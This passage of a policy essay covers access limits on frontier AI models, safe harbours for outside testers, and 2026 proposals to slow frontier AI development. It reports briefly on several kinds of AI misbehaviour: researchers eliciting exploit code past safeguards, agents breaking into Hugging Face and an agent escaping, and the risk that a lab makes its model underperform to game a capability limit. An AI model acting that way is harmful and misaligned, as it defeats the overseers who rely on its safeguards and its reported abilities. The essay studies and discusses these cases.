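If the danger is that careless developers will build powerful models, a university group with good security and no product should be able to apply for an exemption, and so should a rival with safeguards as strong as Anthropic's. But the filter screens requests by their content, regardless of how carefully the people making them work. The safety reason may still be sincere, since slowing all other developers would also slow the careless ones, but a limit meant only to protect Anthropic's lead would look much the same.

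Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to limit distillation, since copying Fable 5's abilities into a model without safeguards could spread dangerous skills and would also take business from the company. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* that experts expected Anthropic's restrictions to hinder Chinese laboratories in particular.

### The US order against foreign users

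Three days after the release, the US government imposed a far broader restriction for a different reason. It told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order in a letter citing national security. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not demand a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, considers this an escalation in the use of export controls.

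The government acted after Amazon reported that its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code that exploited one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic found that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. By early July, Anthropic had restored access, with a new classifier that blocks the technique.

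A Canadian doctoral student in Boston would have had a different complaint against each restriction. Anthropic's limit would have made it harder for the student to design a large training run, but not to analyse data or write an essay. The government's order would have barred the student from using the model for any of these tasks, while an American classmate could have continued if Anthropic had kept the model running. The student could invoke the traditional freedom of research against the government, as LeCun did for foreign users when he compared the order to a ban on printing. American export rules exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, but the exemption covers the results of that research and gives nobody a right to use a company's controlled technology.

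### Safe harbours for outside testers

AI researchers had asked companies for better terms well before Fable 5. In March 2024 a group that included Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and Kevin Klyman proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI models in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue these testers or close their accounts for breaking rules that a safety test has to break. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by members of the group.

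The group had reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside testers. A researcher who tried to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess a threat to national security would have violated the terms of use, although several companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software have had more protection, from companies' promises and from the US Department of Justice.

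In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to support exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' problems came mainly from platforms' control over accounts, not from that law. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre to pass reports on to every affected developer, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. California's expert group also recommended a safe harbour that year.

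The EU's Code of Practice, which Google has also signed, goes further. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as reporting a flaw responsibly before publishing it. Each company still assesses the applications but must publish its criteria.

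Other companies' terms are broadly similar but vary in strictness. OpenAI also reserves its most permissive cybersecurity models for vetted users. By contrast, anyone can build something else with Meta's small open model, Muse Glimmer, without Meta's permission. Researchers who need a frontier model don't have that option because the strongest models are all closed.

None of the safe-harbour proposals would have settled Lambert's complaint. They protect people who study a company's model, but Lambert wanted to use the model to build other models.

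### The survey of independent researchers

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (October 2026) suggests that the larger complaint about access is common. In a survey of the coalition's members, 72 percent of independent AI researchers named a lack of transparency from AI developers as a major barrier to their work, and 55 percent of all the researchers surveyed said their personal safety was getting worse. The coalition also complains that funders have moved money from present harms, such as biased decisions and disinformation, to speculative ones.

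The coalition announced these figures without a sample size or response rate, so they are hard to interpret. If 25 AI researchers answered, 72 percent would be 18 people, and even a random sample of that size could easily be off by 18 percentage points. The sample was not random either. The coalition campaigns for access to company data and its members take no money from big technology companies, so people who have struggled to get access are more likely to join, and researchers who work happily with a company's cooperation would be missing. The survey is good evidence that committed outsiders feel shut out, but it can't establish how many AI researchers do. "Lack of transparency" is also broad, covering both secret training data and restrictive terms of use.

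### What a company owes outside researchers

Academic freedom has mostly meant freedom from interference. It does not give a biologist the right to use another laboratory's microscope. Under Anthropic's limit, researchers could still choose their questions, publish their answers, and use Opus 4.8, a competitor's model or their own skill. If Fable 5 is viewed as a tool, it belongs to Anthropic, which can refuse to help its rivals as other businesses do. That defence would be weaker if every leading developer adopted the same limit, because only company staff could then use the best models for AI research.

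Outside researchers have a much stronger claim to study Fable 5 than to build with it. Anthropic defends its place at the frontier partly by arguing, in its February risk report, that building leading models lets it investigate their dangers and inform the world about them, and that this gives it credibility it would otherwise lack. It also publishes most of its longer-term safety research. Readers can reasonably ask for a chance to check what the company tells them.

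Anthropic does let some outsiders check its claims. It gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, unpublished material for a review of the same risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Invited reviewers can evidently be blunt, but Anthropic chose them and decided what to show them, and a critic it would rather avoid has no similar way to get access.

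Security is the best reason for limiting even this kind of access. A professor's attempt to jailbreak a model looks just like a criminal's, so a company that let everyone try would find it harder to catch attackers. The company can solve much of this problem by checking who the professor is, as Anthropic already does for life scientists. An outside body could decide disputed applications, as with managed access to hazardous biological findings.

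Cost is a smaller obstacle. Fable 5 launched at 10 dollars per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and 50 dollars per million output tokens. At those prices, 10,000 tests, each with 2,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, would have cost 2,700 dollars. A doctoral student might struggle to pay that, but a company that sells access at the normal price loses nothing by selling it to a critic. Companies could therefore be required to admit testers without being required to pay for their tests, although access should be free under the EU's code.

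Some safety researchers need to build models to study them. For example, a university group might want to find out whether removing certain biology papers from the training text makes a model less useful for designing weapons. It would have to train several models from scratch, and a request for help with the training software could trigger Anthropic's filter. Opus 4.8 might still do the job, but more slowly or less well. The group competes with nobody and works on a danger that Anthropic takes seriously, so it has as good a claim to a verification programme as the biologists who already have one.

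## The 2026 statement by AI company staff asking for means to slow down

Anthropic's limit on Claude Fable 5 hindered other AI developers but not Anthropic. Seven weeks after the model's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more than 500 of its staff asked the US government to help prepare a way to slow every leading developer, including Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the same statement. Some of the most senior company researchers were asking for the means to impose a restriction, contrary to the common assumption that company researchers resist restrictions and academics favour them.

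### What the signatories requested

Pacing the Frontier (2026) appeared online on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say society may need the option to "buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

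Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the staff did not yet ask anybody to slow down. They also left open what should trigger a slowdown and who would enforce it. A technical tool might be a way to verify how much computing power a foreign laboratory is using, and a governance tool might be a treaty with penalties for using too much.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies wanted help. Two companies might both rather slow down together than race. But each can take the lead by racing if the other slows down, and will fall behind if it slows down while the other races. So both race and end up with the result they like less. They could agree privately to slow down, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. It is therefore consistent for a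 researcher to work at full speed while asking the government to restrict that work for everyone.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but some people who worry about AI thought it too mild. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replies that the wording is deliberately vague so that people with different views of the danger could sign. The signers' published comments do show different views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI writes that the world may soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that company staff want the option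 of slowing down, but not that they support any particular rule.

### Who signed

Signatories had to provide a company email address or a document such as a photograph of their staff badge to prove where they worked, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). This meant the organisers could also verify people who wanted to stay anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first evening, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison, and the signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

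The current chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed, as did DeepMind's chief strategy officer. In 2024, every current OpenAI employee who signed the letter on the right to warn did so anonymously. Two years later, the company's head of safety signed by name, which was easier because her employer supported the request. Zhao took a greater risk, because Meta's chief executive published an article against such ideas on the same day.

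Most staff at these companies did not sign. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of those at Google's AI divisions. Huxiu put Anthropic's share at about a quarter, so the share depends heavily on how one counts the staff. The signatories also included recruiters and salespeople. The list shows that many leading company researchers, though not necessarily most company researchers, want governments to be able to restrict their field.

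In the first 47 published comments, no one appeals to freedom of inquiry, even as a reason for caution. Signatories with reservations had other concerns. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would put AI in the hands of a few. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, warned against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risk and stifle innovation.

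### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had organised two earlier and better-known appeals. They were an open letter in March 2023 and an October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks).

| Appeal | Request | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Laboratories should stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months; if they won't, governments should impose a moratorium | Mostly people outside the leading laboratories, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
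| Superintelligence statement (2025) | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support | Scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and many public figures from outside science |
| Pacing the Frontier (2026) | The US government should support work on tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary | Staff of frontier AI companies |

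More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, but no laboratory stopped, and Musk founded xAI a few months later. Huxiu describes that letter as outsiders shouting at insiders to stop, and the 2026 statement as insiders asking the government to intervene. A few insiders signed in 2023, though, including Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton of DeepMind, who signed again in 2026. The 2023 organisers also checked names less carefully at first, and briefly listed Yann LeCun, who had not signed.

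The two earlier appeals would have restricted research much more than the 2026 statement would. But the 2025 statement would have given scientists as a group a say in when the ban ended, which has something in common with academic freedom. The staff who signed in 2026 addressed their request to a government and gave the wider scientific community no particular role.

### Amodei's essay

In September, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must actually slow how fast they improve their models. His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. His second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face misbehaved in a way that would have been catastrophic in a more capable system. He worries that within six to twelve months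 a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown would achieve little if it only delayed the same models by a year, so his argument depends on people using the time well.

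His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
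3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, embedded evaluators, and asked governments to require it of other companies. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Embedded evaluators could improve openness to checking, one of the four conditions of academic freedom, because they would see the training process as well as the finished model. How much they improve it would depend on who chooses them and whether they may publish what they find. But having evaluators doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. In Amodei's essay, the actual limits on progress depend on other companies and governments.

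White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed his essay, while policymakers disagreed about what to do. Gonzalez's *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for American regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and said his company was working with Anthropic and Google. Company staff had asked the government to act, but earlier that month the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI had urged the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

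### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises their two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment.

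They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th piece of text before seeing it, then over $N$ pieces

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity that a laboratory could not go below without proving its safeguards were good enough.

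Perplexity is easy to measure and falls fairly smoothly as models improve, so it would give regulators some warning. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Two models may predict text equally well even if only one has had months of training in breaking into computers. A laboratory close to the limit would also want its model to look worse than it is, and could easily make it predict text badly.

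Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman did say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. Still, a limit restricts nobody unless someone sets a number and enforces it. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published that same month, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, the development that the signatories wanted to be able to slow.

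### The case against a slowdown

On the day the staff statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in the Wall Street Journal that the truly dangerous idea is that AI is safe only if very few people control it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had made a related argument at VivaTech in June 2025. He said that anyone who wants to develop AI safely should do it in the open, as medical researchers do, instead of in a dark room and then telling everyone the result is safe. Both men also have commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that would have to slow down, and Meta was trying to catch up with the leading AI companies.

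Huang's point about openness is a good one, and Amodei's embedded evaluators partly address it. But it doesn't show that development should go faster, because how much a laboratory publishes doesn't determine how quickly it progresses.

Other opponents think the leading companies want rules that protect their lead. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of using fear to get regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. The timing also made supporters of open models suspicious. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had just nearly matched the performance of the best American models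 at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). One commenter quoted by Huxiu asked whether the leading companies wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose.

Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. He would regulate the pace of the very best models without constraining developers who are catching up. Whether a limit protects the leaders depends on whether it also slows their challengers. If a rule halved everyone's rate of progress, a challenger six months behind would need a year to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader would be just as far ahead in ability. If the rule halved only the leader's rate, the challenger would catch up in a year.

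Amodei's version is therefore hard to describe as entrenchment. It creates a different problem, because a challenger who catches up must then accept the same limit, and American law could not make a Chinese developer do so. Exemptions may also help small companies less than he expects. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute the claim that a $500 million revenue threshold spares them the burden of complying.

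Academics were as divided as the companies. Bengio, Hinton and Russell have supported stronger restrictions than anything the company staff requested. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan instead recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, for instance to cyberattacks and other misuse. They expect AI to transform society, but think that how fast people and organisations change will matter more than how fast models improve. If they are right, slowing frontier AI development would improve safety less than Amodei hopes, because much of the danger would come from models that already exist. Their approach looks weaker against a sudden acceleration, since institutions adapt slowly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

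Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan, Zuckerberg, Huang and Sacks base their cases on power, competition and what would work, not on academic freedom. These may be better arguments, because a limit on the largest training runs would directly affect a handful of companies and hardly any scholars. Among the prominent opponents, LeCun comes closest to an academic freedom argument when he compares limits on AI to a ban on printing.

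### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies risk little by asking for limits that nobody has written down, so a draft law better tests what they will accept. In June 2026 Amodei published a plan modelled on aviation regulation. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), independent testers would have to examine every model above a computing threshold for dangers such as help with bioweapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block unsafe releases.

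On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, a part that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

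The requirement to go to court would make a large difference. Suppose testers find that a model can guide a novice through most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus, but nobody knows whether a novice would succeed. The June plan would have let officials block the model for failing its test, while the draft bill would require them to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. That is nearly impossible when the danger depends on what an unknown person might do later. The signatories of Pacing the Frontier wanted time to deal with risks before they became emergencies, and a power that applies only when catastrophe is imminent would give them very little time.

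Anthropic has a respectable reason to want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable 5 with a letter, and a government that can stop a model without proving anything could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. But a court could review a blocking order quickly without requiring proof of imminent catastrophe. Legislators could let officials block a model that fails a published test and give the company a prompt appeal.

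The draft fits Anthropic's earlier conduct. The company supported SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Amodei describes the company as ambivalent about SB 1047. Legislators removed a provision from that bill, at Anthropic's request, that would have allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic seems willing to accept enforceable duties to test and report, but more reluctant to let officials stop the company before they can prove serious danger. That position still goes further than Altman and Brockman's November proposal, which included no means of enforcement.

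### How a limit could spare university research

The easiest way to exempt universities is to regulate only very large training runs. A university that trained a single model for 90 days on 500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would use about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or one sixty-fourth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's law. A limit at that level would exempt almost every academic project without mentioning universities. In July, Amodei wrote for Anthropic that he welcomed industry proposals to test only the most capable models and exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and academia.

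But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by three quarters each year, then after three years the same university could train a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. The threshold already misses important company models. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Lowering the threshold would catch those models but would gradually bring universities under the rule too.

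Legislators could instead exempt universities by name, as New York's did in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in 2025. That would protect scholars even if the threshold fell, but it would also encourage companies to avoid the rules by training models through universities. A company might give a university laboratory 200 million dollars' worth of computing to train a model and then license the result. To prevent this, the exemption could lapse when a company pays for a large training run or gets privileged access to the model. A university that trained a frontier model entirely on its own would still be exempt, although its model would be as dangerous as anyone else's. It would be safer to let universities train such models under the same safety rules as companies, much as they already follow safety rules when they handle dangerous pathogens.

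A limit on single training runs also doesn't fit the signatories' main concern well, because automated AI research might consist of thousands of agents running small experiments, none of them near any threshold. A rule could instead cap the total computing that an organisation gives to such agents, and universities would again fall far below the cap. The rule would have to cover models that a company uses only internally. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in his comment on the statement that if governance applied only to public models, the most advanced capabilities would move into private systems that outsiders can't examine.

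All these rules govern conduct, so professors could still choose their questions and publish their answers. But a serious slowdown could conflict with academic freedom over publication. If a professor publishes a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, every developer can do more within the same limit. Officials trying to slow frontier AI development might then want to stop such papers. American law provides a precedent by treating some information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, including scientists outside the government. Applying that approach to AI would restrict expression, and it would hurt academics more than companies, which already keep their best training methods secret.
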